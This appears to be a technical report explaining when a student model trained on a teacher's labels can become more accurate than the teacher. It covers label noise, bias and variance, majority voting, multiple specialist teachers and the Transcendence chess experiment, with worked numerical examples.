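# When a Student Model Can Exceed Its Teacher's Accuracy

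## What it means for a student to exceed its teacher

In machine learning, people often train one model, the student, on answers from a teacher, treating those answers as correct. The teacher can be a language model, a person or a simple rule. This saves money because a teacher can label a million examples for less than specialists would charge for a few thousand. People usually hope the student will come close to its teacher's accuracy, but sometimes it does better, even when trained only on the teacher's answers. This report covers students that differ from their teacher, combine several teachers or receive something the teacher lacked. It does not cover models retrained on their own outputs with nothing added.

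In *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) describe a teacher that classifies texts by sentiment using two rules. It labels a text positive if it contains the word "incredible" and negative if it contains the word "horrible". These outputs are the teacher labels, which many papers call pseudolabels. The ground truth is the sentiment each text really expresses, and accuracy is the share of texts on which an answer matches it. The rules make mistakes, such as giving a positive label to a negative review that begins "It is incredible that anyone finished this film".

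Ground truth is used only to score both models after the student has trained on these labels, and it must come from a source other than the teacher. Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, points out that many benchmarks treat human labels as the truth. On such a benchmark, a model loses a point when it corrects a human mistake.

The teacher's labels don't show which of them are wrong, and a student that copies every label has the same accuracy as the teacher. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) note this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, where they train strong language models on weaker models' labels. Copying is also easy. In the sentiment example, a student that only counts words can give "incredible" a large positive weight, "horrible" a large negative one, and every other word zero. It then matches the rules on every text they label, including their mistakes,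 and has no basis for labeling other texts. Yet according to Lang and colleagues, a student built on SentenceBERT, a pretrained model that turns a text into a list of numbers reflecting its meaning, improves on the rules after training on the same labels.

When a more capable student outperforms the less capable teacher that labelled its data, the result is called weak-to-strong generalization. One might expect greater capacity alone to make the student worse, because a larger model can fit more of the teacher's mistakes. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026) points out that a larger student trained only on flawed labels should, on the face of it, reproduce the flaws.

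### Corrections and losses

A student can gain only by disagreeing with its teacher. Every input falls into one of four groups: both models are right, only the student is right, only the teacher is right, or both are wrong. The teacher's accuracy is the share where both are right plus the share where only the teacher is right. The student's accuracy is the share where both are right plus the share where only the student is right. Subtracting one from the other removes the common part and leaves an identity:

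student accuracy = teacher accuracy + share where only the student is right − share where only the teacher is right

Suppose a teacher has 70% accuracy, and its student corrects it on 10 of every 100 inputs but gets 3 wrong that the teacher got right. The student's accuracy is then 70 + 10 − 3 = 77%. Both models are right on 67 inputs and both are wrong on 20, so the student is 7 points more accurate even though it is still wrong on two thirds of the inputs the teacher got wrong.

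With two possible labels, agreement in this example (the share of inputs on which the two models give the same answer) is 87%. The student's accuracy could be anywhere from 57% to 83%, depending on how often the teacher is right on the 13% of inputs where they disagree. If the disagreements fell at random, the teacher would be right on 70% of them, and the student's accuracy would drop to about 65%. For the student to exceed the teacher, most of the disagreements have to be on inputs the teacher gets wrong.

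How strongly they must gather there depends on the teacher. Liu, Swaminathan and colleagues (2021), in *Exploiting Large-scale Teacher-Student Training for On-device Acoustic Models*, work out the condition for two-label problems. Let *r* be the teacher's error rate. The student does at least as well as the teacher exactly when

(rate of disagreement where the teacher is wrong) ÷ (rate of disagreement where the teacher is right) ≥ (1 − *r*) ÷ *r*

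For the 70% teacher, the threshold is about 2.3. The student in the example disagrees on 10 of the 30 inputs the teacher gets wrong and on 3 of the 70 it gets right, so the ratio of the two disagreement rates is nearly 8. The threshold rises to 9 for a teacher with 90% accuracy and to 99 for one with 99%. This alone makes good teachers hard to beat, whatever the mechanism. With more than two labels, the student can also replace one wrong answer with another, but the accounting identity still holds because such inputs count as wrong for both.

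Liu and colleagues derived the condition after a surprising result in their speech recognition work at Amazon. When transcribed speech was scarce, smaller students with 24 million parameters could outperform teachers with 78 million.

A student's independence from its teacher does not guarantee better accuracy either. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021) separates fidelity, how well a student matches its teacher's predictions, from generalization, how well it predicts new data. Some students that share their teacher's architecture match it poorly and generalize better as a result, but with large teachers, such as ensembles of several networks, closer matching goes with better generalization. In *Report-Derived Labels, an Image Teacher and the Gap to Expert Labels* (2026), a study of knee scans, a student whose training targets came half from its teacher scored below it on expert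 labels. Its AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, was 0.876, against the teacher's 0.896. Only 58 scans had expert labels, so the exact gap is uncertain, but the student also trailed on the much larger set scored against radiology reports, 0.863 to 0.879.

Such a comparison must use the same inputs for both models. The two sentiment rules do not label texts that contain neither keyword, so a student that labels those texts covers more inputs than its teacher without necessarily correcting any of the teacher's mistakes. Lang and colleagues distinguish the two effects, calling the correction of mistakes "pseudolabel correction" and the labeling of additional inputs "coverage expansion".

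### Random and systematic error

Whether a student can avoid a teacher's mistake depends partly on whether the teacher would repeat it. Random errors change when the teacher answers the same question again, while systematic errors recur on that question or others of the same kind.

The bias-variance decomposition makes the distinction exact. Suppose the true answer to a question is 10, and the teacher answers 12 half the time and 14 the other half. Its average answer is 13. The squared errors are 4 and 16, so the mean squared error is 10, and this splits into two parts:

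mean squared error = (average answer − truth)² + variance of the answers around their average = 9 + 1

The squared bias, the systematic part of the error, is 9, and the variance, the random part, is 1. A student that learned to give the teacher's average answer would remove the variance but keep the squared bias.

For multiple-choice questions, *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) describes bias as a tendency to pick one particular wrong option and variance as a tendency to pick inconsistently among the options. Accuracy alone does not distinguish the two. A teacher with a 70% chance of being right on every question has the same expected accuracy as one that is always right on 70% of questions and always wrong on the rest. Taking the most common of many sampled answers to each question would correct all of the first teacher's errors but none of the second's.

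Hägele and colleagues measured the split by asking the same trained model each question at least 30 times. The more their models reasoned before answering, the larger the share of error that came from variance. Repeated answers from a teacher may therefore help most on questions that make it reason at length, though the models date from 2025. Even when variance causes much of the error, the most common answer is not guaranteed to be right. On the multiple-choice benchmarks, the worked examples in the prompt also changed between attempts, so the variance includes some sensitivity to wording.

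An error can be variance in the classical sense and still be systematic for anyone who has only the finished teacher and its labels. Classical statistics measures variance by retraining the teacher on new training sets and seeing how its answers change, so an error caused by an unlucky training set counts as variance. But the finished teacher repeats that error every time. The sentiment rules are an extreme case. Lang and colleagues stress that such a teacher involves no noise process at all, since each text gets the same label however often the rules run.

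Theoretical results about "variance reduction" usually use variance in its classical sense. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2025) averages over the randomness in training both models and finds that a student is more likely to outperform its teacher when its predictions approach the mean of the teachers that could have produced it. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (2026), which studies a simplified model of neural networks, finds that a student can gain by reducing either the teacher's variance or its bias. A student can therefore reduce systematic error too, but this takes more than asking the teacher the same question repeatedly.

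### Four yardsticks

With one teacher that always gives the same answer, "more accurate than the teacher" has one meaning. With several teachers it has at least four. Cunningham sets them out for numerical answers, and calls them weak, medium, strong and super-strong. Write *y* for the truth, *tᵢ* for the answer of teacher *i*, and E for the average over questions. The student's mean squared error can be compared with:

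- the average teacher's error: the mean over teachers of E[(*y* − *tᵢ*)²]
- the error of the averaged answer: E[(*y* − mean of the *tᵢ*)²]
- the error of the best teacher: the smallest E[(*y* − *tᵢ*)²] of any single teacher
- the error of the best teacher on each question: E[smallest (*y* − *tᵢ*)² on that question]

The averaged answer never does worse than the average teacher. The gap between them equals the spread of the teachers' answers around their mean, which follows from the earlier decomposition with different teachers in place of repeated answers. Averaging repeated answers from a single inconsistent teacher helps in the same way.

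A student can pass one yardstick and fail another. Suppose the truth is always 10 and a student always answers 12, for a squared error of 4. Its standing depends on the company it keeps:

| The two teachers' answers | Average teacher | Averaged answer | Best teacher | Best teacher on each question | The student, with error 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 and 13 on every question | 9 | 0 | 9 | 9 | loses only to the averaged answer |
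| 10 and 16 on every question | 18 | 9 | 0 | 0 | beats the average teacher and the averaged answer |
| 10 on its own half of the questions, 16 on the other half | 18 | 9 | 18 | 0 | loses only to the best teacher on each question |

Cunningham observes that either the averaged answer or the best teacher can be the harder target. Cunningham also holds that beating the best teacher on each question takes more than averaging or combining specialists, and requires interpolation between teachers, better prior assumptions or the use of tacit knowledge. This claim is too strong for numerical answers. If two teachers say 7 and 13 and the correct answer is 10, their average beats both, and this can happen on every question. The claim is right about voting on labels, because a majority vote can never return a correct label that no teacher gave.

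Papers differ in the benchmark they use, often without much discussion. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, apply the term "transcendence" only to a model that outperforms the best of the experts who produced its data. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, compare three benchmarks: the combined labels the student trained on, the best single teacher, and the same student trained on ground truth. They prove that success on one does not imply success on another.

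The teachers' scores also do not determine whether the student will be more accurate than they are. Li and Cai construct two situations in which the teachers have the same average squared error, 5, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. The student's error depends on whether the teachers' largest errors lie in a direction the student can represent, because it inherits only the part of their error that does.

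### Where an improvement can come from

A student's improvement over its teacher can come from four sources: regularities in the teacher's answers, the structure of the inputs, what the student already has, and an outside signal.

Regularities in the answers are the only source of improvement over the teacher that needs nothing beyond the labels. If the errors differ but the correct answers agree, the most common answer is better than a typical one. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call this skill denoising in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*. They distinguish it from skill selection, in which each teacher writes mostly about what it knows, so the typical answer to a legal question comes from a lawyer. In their category of skill generalization, a model combines facts that no single teacher had all of, which depends on the student's assumptions about how facts fit together as well as on the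 labels.

The inputs carry information even without labels. The review that calls a film incredible in order to condemn it resembles many other hostile reviews, and the rules label some of those correctly because they contain "horrible". A student that treats similar texts alike cannot learn the rules' mistake on this review without also mislabeling the similar ones. Lang and colleagues base their theory on this pattern.

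The student may also draw on what it learned before training on the teacher's labels. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) analyses a student that learns the easy, task-specific part of a problem from the teacher and retains the hard part from its own pretraining. Limits on the student can also help. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists the student's advantages assumed in earlier theories: greater capacity, heavier or different regularisation (any limit that keeps a model from fitting its labels exactly), or training that stops earlier. It then considers a student that has none of these advantages and too few labels to reproduce the teacher exactly. For numerical answers, *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, 2024) relates the size of the gain to the student's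 misfit, the error it still makes against the teacher's labels after training.

An outside signal is anything correlated with the truth that reaches the student by a route other than the teacher's answers. It matters most where the student would otherwise be limited by the data processing inequality, the theorem that processing data cannot add information about its source. The result of a game is one example, since a program that plays against itself finds out whether it won regardless of what a human player would have advised. Cunningham (2026) observes in *Knowledge-Creating LLMs* that language models trained on human judgment have rarely gone beyond human expertise, while those trained directly against a source of truth have begun to produce new discoveries. This observation is about practice, whereas Cunningham's earlier argument was that pure imitation can, in principle, beat the people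 it imitates.

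## When the teacher's errors are random

A student can remove random errors because they are spread across different wrong answers. Suppose a teacher sorts photographs of birds into four species. When shown a robin, it answers "robin" 40% of the time and each of the other three species 20% of the time, and it may change its answer if it sees the same photograph again. Out of a thousand robin photographs, it labels about 400 correctly and gives each wrong label to about 200. Most of the labels are wrong, but the right label is still twice as common as any other.

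The student usually sees one label per photograph. If it can tell that the robins are alike, but cannot tell which of them the teacher mislabelled, it has to make the same prediction for all of them. Most classifiers and language models learn by minimising cross-entropy, the average of −log *q*, where *q* is the probability the student gave to the label in its training data. When label *k* appears with frequency *pₖ*, the loss is

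loss = −(*p₁* log *q₁* + *p₂* log *q₂* + *p₃* log *q₃* + *p₄* log *q₄*)

and it is lowest when every *qₖ* equals *pₖ*. For the robins that minimum is 1.33, using natural logarithms. A student that put 97% on "robin" and 1% on each other species would have a loss of 2.78, because the 600 wrong labels would cost it so much. Training therefore moves the student towards the teacher's frequencies of 40, 20, 20 and 20%, and not towards certainty about the right answer.

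### Picking an answer or sampling one

Whether this student exceeds its teacher depends on how it turns those probabilities into an answer. If it picks the most probable species, it outputs "robin" every time, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the labels accumulate. If it samples in proportion to the probabilities, it is right 40% of the time, like the teacher.

Language models usually work somewhere between the two. Sampling at temperature *T* raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to one. The student's accuracy on robins is 57% at a temperature of 0.5, 84% at 0.25 and 99.7% at 0.1, so sampling at a low temperature is nearly as accurate as picking.

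The teacher could gain in the same way. Someone who asked it about one robin photograph 100 times and took the most common answer would be right about 99% of the time. The student has the advantage of giving that answer on the first attempt. Comparing a student that picks its most probable answer with a teacher that samples therefore partly measures the difference between those two ways of answering. If the teacher already picks its most probable answer, there is much less random error to remove.

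How often the teacher gives each answer limits both methods. *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* (2025) shows that a vote over unlimited samples is right on a question exactly when the correct answer is the single most probable one.

### How much noise the labels can carry

Researchers study wrong training labels under the name of label noise. Let *K* be the number of possible answers and α the share of labels that are wrong. Under symmetric noise the wrong labels fall evenly on the other *K* − 1 answers, so each of those has frequency α/(*K* − 1). The truth leads when

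1 − α > α/(*K* − 1), or equivalently α < (*K* − 1)/*K*

The teacher only has to do better than guessing for the student to surpass it. With two possible answers, the teacher can be wrong on almost 50% of inputs, with four on almost 75%, and with ten on almost 90%.

In *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022) prove that neural networks can reach this threshold. Their argument also covers inputs that leave the true answer uncertain. If answer *k* is correct with probability *pₖ*, the teacher's label is *k* with probability

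*qₖ* = α/(*K* − 1) + (1 − α − α/(*K* − 1)) *pₖ*

Below the threshold, the bracketed term is positive, so the most probable label is also the one most likely to be correct. The proof assumes that the student's predictions converge to the label frequencies as the data grow without limit, and it doesn't show how many labels would be enough.

That number can be large. In *Can VLM Pseudo-Labels Train a Time-Series QA Model That Outperforms the VLM?*, Fujimura, Dohi and colleagues (2025) trained students to sort curves into ten shapes after replacing some of the correct labels with random wrong ones. With 80% of the labels right, the student reached 99.5% accuracy. With 40% right, four times the threshold, it averaged only 47.2% after training on 9,000 labels, and its score varied widely between runs.

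Real teachers rarely spread their mistakes evenly. If a teacher that mislabels robins always calls them sparrows, all the wrong labels fall in one class, so the tolerable share of wrong labels drops to 50% however many species there are. Priebe and colleagues tested this kind of noise by moving a share of each class's labels to the next class, and their networks tolerated it up to about that limit.

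Error rates can also differ from input to input. In the survey *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, Diochnos (2026) describes Massart noise, in which harder inputs get more wrong labels but the error rate stays below one half everywhere. The correct label is therefore still the most frequent one for every input. If the error rate exceeds one half on some inputs, the student can end up less accurate than its teacher. Suppose a teacher answers questions with two possible answers, and is always right on three quarters of them but right only 20% of the time on the rest. The teacher's accuracy is 80%, but a student that learns the teacher's most frequent answer to each question will get the remaining quarter wrong and score 75%.

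### What noise costs in labels

For two classes, the classical account of the cost is Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*. Let η be the chance that any label is wrong, and consider a candidate rule that is itself wrong on a share *d* of inputs. The rule disagrees with a label when the rule is wrong and the label right, or the other way round:

rate of disagreement = *d*(1 − η) + (1 − *d*)η = η + *d*(1 − 2η)

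The true rule has *d* = 0 and disagrees with a share η of the labels, while every other rule disagrees with more. Choosing the rule with the fewest disagreements therefore still works, but the noise shrinks the gap between the true rule and a rule with error ε from ε to ε(1 − 2η). Detecting a gap reliably takes a number of labels that grows with one over its square. If there are *N* candidate rules, one of them true, and the learner accepts a probability δ of failure, it is enough to have

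*m* = 2 ln(2*N*/δ) ÷ [ε²(1 − 2η)²]

labels, in the form that Diochnos proves. The noise multiplies the bound by 1/(1 − 2η)². That is 4 times at an error rate of 25%, 25 times at 40%, 100 times at 45% and 2,500 times at 49%. With a million candidate rules, a target error of 5% and 99% confidence, the formula gives about 15,300 labels without noise and 382,000 at η = 0.4. Both figures are sufficient numbers, not necessary ones, and later bounds are lower when ε is small. The formula also assumes that the teacher's errors are independent of the input.

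The best-known experiment on neural networks found a similar effect. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017), Rolnick, Veit and colleagues kept a fixed set of correctly labelled images and added up to 100 randomly labelled ones for each. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with 100 added per correct one, about 11 of every 101 labels were right, compared with 10.1 if all had been random. A small convolutional network still reached 91% accuracy on clean test images, while a perceptron, the simplest kind of network, fell to 40%.

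The network needed 2,000 correct labels to reach 90% accuracy when there were 10 random labels for each correct one, and 10,000 when there were 50. Including the random labels, the training set grew from 22,000 to 510,000, about 23 times. This is close to the classical rule's prediction of 21.5 times, the square of the 4.6-fold drop in the correct digit's lead over each wrong digit. Rolnick and colleagues attribute the result to the adjustments made within a training batch, which roughly cancel for random labels but add up for correct ones. They also biased the noise towards particular wrong digits, and accuracy held until the most common wrong label was almost as frequent as the right one.

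These errors were artificial, however. The noise could depend on which digit an image showed but not on the image itself, whereas a real teacher tends to fail on particular images. To measure the difference this makes, Fujimura and colleagues also trained their student on labels from GPT-4o, a model released in 2024, which was given plots of the curves and labeled 81.7% of them correctly. The student reached 93.1%, well above its teacher but about 6 points below the student whose labels had a similar share of random errors. GPT-4o had labeled most of the cubic curves in one region as sigmoid, and the student learned to do the same.

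### Asking the teacher again

Before relying on this mechanism, it is worth checking how many of the teacher's errors are random. One can ask the teacher a few hundred questions with known answers, 20 or 30 times each under varied wording, and count the questions on which its most frequent answer is wrong. Averaging does not remove those errors. If 30 of 300 questions have them, they affect about 10% of inputs, give or take 3 points, and this mechanism alone cannot raise the student's accuracy above about 90%, however many labels the student gets. Another mechanism may still remove some of them, for example when similar examples have correct labels.

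A mistake survives averaging if it is more common than the correct answer. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) uses the term "self-consistent error" more narrowly, only for cases where all 15 samples repeat the same mistake.

On hard questions, the most common answer can often be wrong. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, drew 64 answers to each of the 198 graduate-level science questions in GPQA Diamond. Taking the majority answer raised accuracy only from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama-3-8B, so wrong answers led on more than 60% of questions for both. On most questions voting lowered the chance of a right answer, as it does wherever a wrong answer clearly leads. Both are small, older models. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026), which covers three models, the majority of 16 answers was right 78.4% of the time. A correct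 answer appeared among the 16 in 87.7% of cases, but a student that learns frequencies cannot favor it when it is in the minority.

Drawing more answers won't fix this. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) gives a formula for the effective number of votes when the errors in *N* answers have an average correlation ρ:

effective votes = *N* ÷ (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

At a correlation of 0.3, eight answers are worth 2.6 independent ones, and even an unlimited number is worth only 3.3.

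Without ground truth, a teacher's consistency doesn't show how many of its most common answers are correct. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), GPT-4.1 gave its most common answer to GPQA questions 89% of the time on average, but its accuracy was 48%.

Some answers depend on the prompt's wording. On ordering puzzles in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4.1's answers matched 96.4% of the time when the prompt was identical and 87.9% when the presentation changed. Repeating an identical prompt can therefore make an error look more stable than it is. It can also make the teacher look more accurate than it is. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) describes an experiment in which shuffling the answer options cut the accuracy of the majority answer from 50% to 29%. A sensible rule is to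 vary whatever will vary across the student's training set and hold the rest fixed. If one prompt template will produce all the labels, any error the template causes is systematic for that student.

Varying how the teacher works can turn some repeated errors into random ones. *From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures* (2026) reports on models that plan sequences of tool calls. When Qwen3.5-9B ran the same procedure again, it chose the same wrong plan in 24 of 25 cases. When GPT-4o-mini used a second, different procedure, it repeated its first wrong choice in only 5 of 22 cases. Varying the procedure helps a student only if the correct answer then becomes the teacher's most common one, and spreading the answers more widely can also make the correct answer less common.

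The evidence is mixed on whether reasoning makes errors more random. Hägele and colleagues found that longer reasoning raises the random share of the error, though when Althoubi switched reasoning on and off in the same Qwen3 models, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match with reasoning on, in all ten comparisons. But reasoning also cut the share of problems on which fewer than half the answers were right, from an average of 37% to 14%. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, using eight answers instead of one removed about a quarter of the errors, whether reasoning was on or off. Neither study replaces counting the teacher's errors on the questions being used.

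### When the student memorises the noise

So far the student has been unable to tell the mislabelled robins from the others. A large network often can, because every photograph is different, and with enough training it may fit each label exactly. Picking the most probable answer then no longer protects it from the teacher's errors. In *Distributional Generalization*, Nakkiran and Bansal (2020) relabelled 30% of the cats in a set of photographs from "animal" to "object" and trained a network until it fitted every label. The network then labelled roughly 30% of new cats as objects, while its answers for other animals were largely unaffected. It gave one fixed answer per image, but across many images its answers resembled those of a student that samples.

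Memorising does less harm when errors are rare. Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, trained a small language model on four-digit additions, 5% of which had wrong answers. At first the model gave the correct sum for nearly all the mislabelled additions. It later memorised the wrong answers, but it still solved almost every new addition.

Networks don't always fit the right labels before the wrong ones, the order that would make it safe to stop training early. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, trained two-layer networks on addition modulo 113 and found that they fitted the wrong labels slightly before the right ones. Smaller or more strongly regularised networks often gave the true answer even for mislabelled training items. Larger ones also learned the rule, but memorised noise masked it. With 80% of the labels wrong, keeping only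 the dominant frequency in each neuron's weights brought test accuracy close to 100%. This requires knowing the mathematical form of the solution, which is rarely known for real tasks.

As Angluin and Laird's formula implies, a student that has found the truth still disagrees with every wrong label, so a perfect fit to a noisy teacher's labels suggests memorisation. The repeated questions show how much agreement to expect from a student that hasn't memorised. Suppose there are two possible answers, and the teacher is right 70% of the time on nine tenths of the questions and 20% of the time on the rest. The teacher's accuracy is 65%, but a student that has learned the teacher's most frequent answers agrees with 0.9 × 70% + 0.1 × 80% = 71% of its labels.

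| Student | Accuracy on new inputs | Agreement with its training labels | Agreement with the teacher on new inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned the teacher's most frequent answers | 90% | 71% | 71% |
| Memorised every label and behaves like a sampler on new inputs | 65% | 100% | 59% |

If a student agrees with its training labels far more often than expected, or far more often than it agrees with the teacher on new inputs, that suggests memorisation. Ground truth for the training inputs allows a more direct test. Fujimura and colleagues' student was right on 92.4% of the curves it had trained on, but only 81.7% of their labels were correct, so it cannot have memorised all the labels.

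## When several teachers make different errors

Asking a second teacher might correct a mistake that the first makes every time it is asked, because the second may not share it. Suppose three teachers each answer yes-or-no questions with 70% accuracy, and their errors are independent, meaning that one teacher's mistake on a question doesn't change the chance that the others make one. All three are right on 0.7³ = 34.3% of questions, and exactly two are right on 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 44.1%, so the majority is right on 78.4%. With five such teachers, the majority would be right on 83.7%, and with eleven, on 92.2%.

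A student can learn the teachers' majority answer without anyone counting votes. If a randomly chosen teacher labels each training question, and nothing in the question shows which teacher it was, the student learns how often the teachers as a group give each answer. The student's most probable answer is then the one the teachers give most often.

The size of the gain depends on how the errors overlap. All the teachers in this table have 70% accuracy:

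| How the three teachers' errors fall | Questions that any given pair both get wrong | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|---|
| Never two on the same question | 0% | 100% |
| Independently | 9% | 78.4% |
| All three on the same questions | 30% | 70% |
| Always exactly two on the same question | 15% | 55% |

In the last row, the teachers make a total of 90 errors per 100 questions. Each wrong majority vote involves only two of those errors, so the majority is wrong on 45 questions.

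Two specialists are enough to correct each other's errors. Suppose a lawyer and a doctor answer questions with four options, half on law and half on medicine. Each is always right in their own field and guesses at random in the other, so each scores 50% + 12.5% = 62.5%. On a legal question, the lawyer is always right and the doctor is right a quarter of the time, so the right answer makes up 62.5% of their pooled answers and each wrong answer makes up 12.5%. A student that samples from these frequencies also scores 62.5%, but a student that picks the most probable answer gets every question right.

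This works because the doctor's guesses are spread across the possible answers. If the doctor gave the same wrong answer to a legal question every time, the right and wrong answers would tie, and if a second doctor shared the misconception, the wrong answer would win. The right answer's lead also shrinks as the number of fields grows. With *k* specialists, each perfect in one field and guessing in the others, the right answer leads each wrong answer by 1/*k*, or one percentage point for 100 specialists. The student then needs many more labels to detect the lead.

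### Sampling from the mixture

Zhang and colleagues turned these observations into a theorem. They assume that all the teachers answer the same range of inputs, that a teacher chosen uniformly at random labels each one, and that the student has unlimited data and can fit any function. Let *fᵢ*(*y*|*x*) be the probability that teacher *i* gives answer *y* to input *x*. A student that minimises cross-entropy then learns exactly the average of the *k* teachers:

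*f*(*y*|*x*) = [*f₁*(*y*|*x*) + … + *fₖ*(*y*|*x*)] ÷ *k*

If the student samples from this mixture, its expected score cannot exceed the best teacher's. Expected score is linear in the answer probabilities, so the student's expected score is the average of the teachers' expected scores.

This limit does not apply to low-temperature sampling, because such sampling is not linear. As the temperature falls towards zero, the student's score approaches the score it would get by always picking the most probable answer. Sampling beats the best teacher at every temperature below some threshold if and only if always picking the most probable answer does. The theorem does not establish whether the most probable answer is right, which depends on the teachers.

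The student averages its teachers' probabilities, so low-temperature sampling picks the answer with the highest average, which can differ from the majority vote that Zhang and colleagues describe. Averaging can produce the right answer even when every teacher's most likely answer is wrong. Suppose two teachers each give the right answer 40% of the time, and each gives its own wrong answer the other 60%. The right answer then leads the average with 40%, against 30% for each wrong answer. Averaging can also miss a right answer that would win a vote. If two teachers give the right answer 51% of the time and the same wrong answer 49%, and a third always gives that wrong answer, the right answer wins the vote two to one but averages only 34%.

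In a small simulation by Zhang and colleagues, a student removed its teachers' systematic errors. Each of the five teachers sorted points into ten classes using its own distorted version of the correct rule, and always gave the same answer for the same point. The student trained on 10,000 points, each labelled by a randomly chosen teacher. It still beat the best teacher when the distortions were large and the temperature was low.

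### The chess experiment

For their main experiment, Zhang and colleagues used about a billion games that people played on the website Lichess between January and October 2023. They trained separate language models with 50 million parameters on games by players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 or 1500. The models learned to predict the next character in the written record of a game. Their input did not include the board, the rules or the players' ratings. Each model then played 300 games against three levels of Stockfish, a strong chess program, and lost any game in which it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

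At a temperature of 0.001, the models capped at 1000 and 1300 both reached ratings of around 1500, well above the rating of any player in their training data. At a temperature of 1 they did not exceed their caps, as the theorem predicts. The model capped at 1500 did not clearly exceed its cap at any temperature.

To find where the improvement came from, the researchers examined 100 games that the model capped at 1000 played against Stockfish's lowest level. For each move, they sampled 100 alternatives from the model at a temperature of 1 and used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each. Lowering the temperature to 0.001 raised the average chance of winning from 37.8% to 39.95%, and the model chose Stockfish's preferred move 29.6% of the time, up from 22.6%. The gain in the chance of winning was uneven, exceeding 5 percentage points in some positions. This fits the idea that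 weak players mostly play sensibly and lose through occasional blunders, which differ from player to player.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the third model failed because its teachers were too alike. They write that a player rated 1000 resembles "a noisy 1500 rated player", but that a player rated 1500 does not resemble a noisy 2000. They measured the variety of moves in positions that occurred more than 100 times, and found less variety at each higher cap. This evidence is limited to three models and to common positions, mostly in openings and endgames. The measure also counts choices between equally good moves, which give a student no errors to remove.

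The experiment also does not separate the effect of differences between players from the effect of each player's own inconsistency. A player's rating of 1000 already reflects their random blunders, so a model that imitated one such player at a low temperature might also have outplayed them. Pooling weak players' games is also no substitute for using strong players' games. *CHSM8* (2026) reports that a newer chess model played 200 games against the released model capped at 1500, winning 163 and losing 7, and says a large gap was expected because of the cap.

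### Controlling the teachers' errors

Abreu and colleagues invented both the facts and the teachers, so they could set how much the teachers' errors overlapped, which nobody can do in chess. Their world had about 25,000 fictional entities and 54,500 facts, such as where a person died or who wrote a film. Each simulated teacher had the correct version of a fixed share of the facts. For the rest, the researchers gave it a false version by swapping in another entity of the same type. They then trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on paragraphs stating the teachers' versions, and tested whether it could complete the true facts.

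In the first test, which covers "skill denoising," every teacher wrote equally about everything. With 100 teachers who each knew 20% of the facts, the student completed over 80% of them correctly, but at a temperature of 1 its accuracy stayed close to 20%. On a typical fact, about 20 teachers agreed on the truth while the other 80 gave many different wrong answers. The result confirms the theorem under conditions chosen to suit it, since the researchers drew each teacher's errors independently.

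People's answers naturally vary on matters of opinion. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) compared language models with people at estimating how a group would judge something, and found one model's estimate comparable to the average of three to five people's own labels. Because the ground truth is the group's average view, each person's honest opinion is a noisy measurement of it, so individuals are easier to beat than on a factual question.

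### Teachers who write about what they know

The theorem assumes that every teacher is equally likely to label an input. This assumption often fails in a useful way, because people tend to write about subjects they know. Abreu and colleagues call this skill selection, and Cunningham calls it specialization.

When teachers write more of the text in the fields they know best, a student can be more accurate than every teacher, even when sampling at a temperature of 1. Suppose a lawyer and a doctor are each right on 90% of questions in their own field and 40% in the other's, so each has 65% accuracy overall. If each writes 80% of the text in their own field, the student is right 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 40% = 80% of the time. If they write equally about both fields, its accuracy is 65%, and if each writes 80% of the text in the other's field, it falls to 50%.

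For two teachers *a* and *b*, Abreu and colleagues prove that a student that samples can beat both only if

E[(score of *a* − score of *b*) × (share of labels from *a* − share of labels from *b*)] > 0

where both differences are for the same question and E averages over questions. The teacher who is better on a question has to supply more of its labels, on balance. The condition is necessary but not sufficient. If one teacher is better on every question and also writes more, the inequality holds, but mixing in the other teacher's answers can only lower the student's score.

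In the matching experiment, the researchers divided the facts into 5,000 areas and varied how strongly teachers kept to the areas they knew. With enough teachers, the student reached nearly perfect accuracy even when each teacher knew only 1% of the facts, and accuracy rose as teachers wrote less outside their expertise. In real text, however, the people who write the most about a subject can be wrong about it. Cunningham gives the example of astrology. Astrologers write the most about it, so a model that imitates the typical writer will describe the traits of Virgos as if they were fact.

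Developers can also choose which teacher covers which questions. Liang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Consolidate*, trained six specialists from one starting model and combined them into a single student of the same size. The student wrote its own answers, and the specialist in each question's field supplied the target probabilities at each step. Averaged over the six fields, the student scored 73.57 and the starting model 70.10, while the specialists averaged 73.67 in their own fields. Perception was the only field in which the student beat the specialist, by 62.90 to 61.63. This comparison is demanding because it measures the student against the best teacher in each field. A student that nearly matches all six specialists in their own fields probably beats each of them on average across all six fields.

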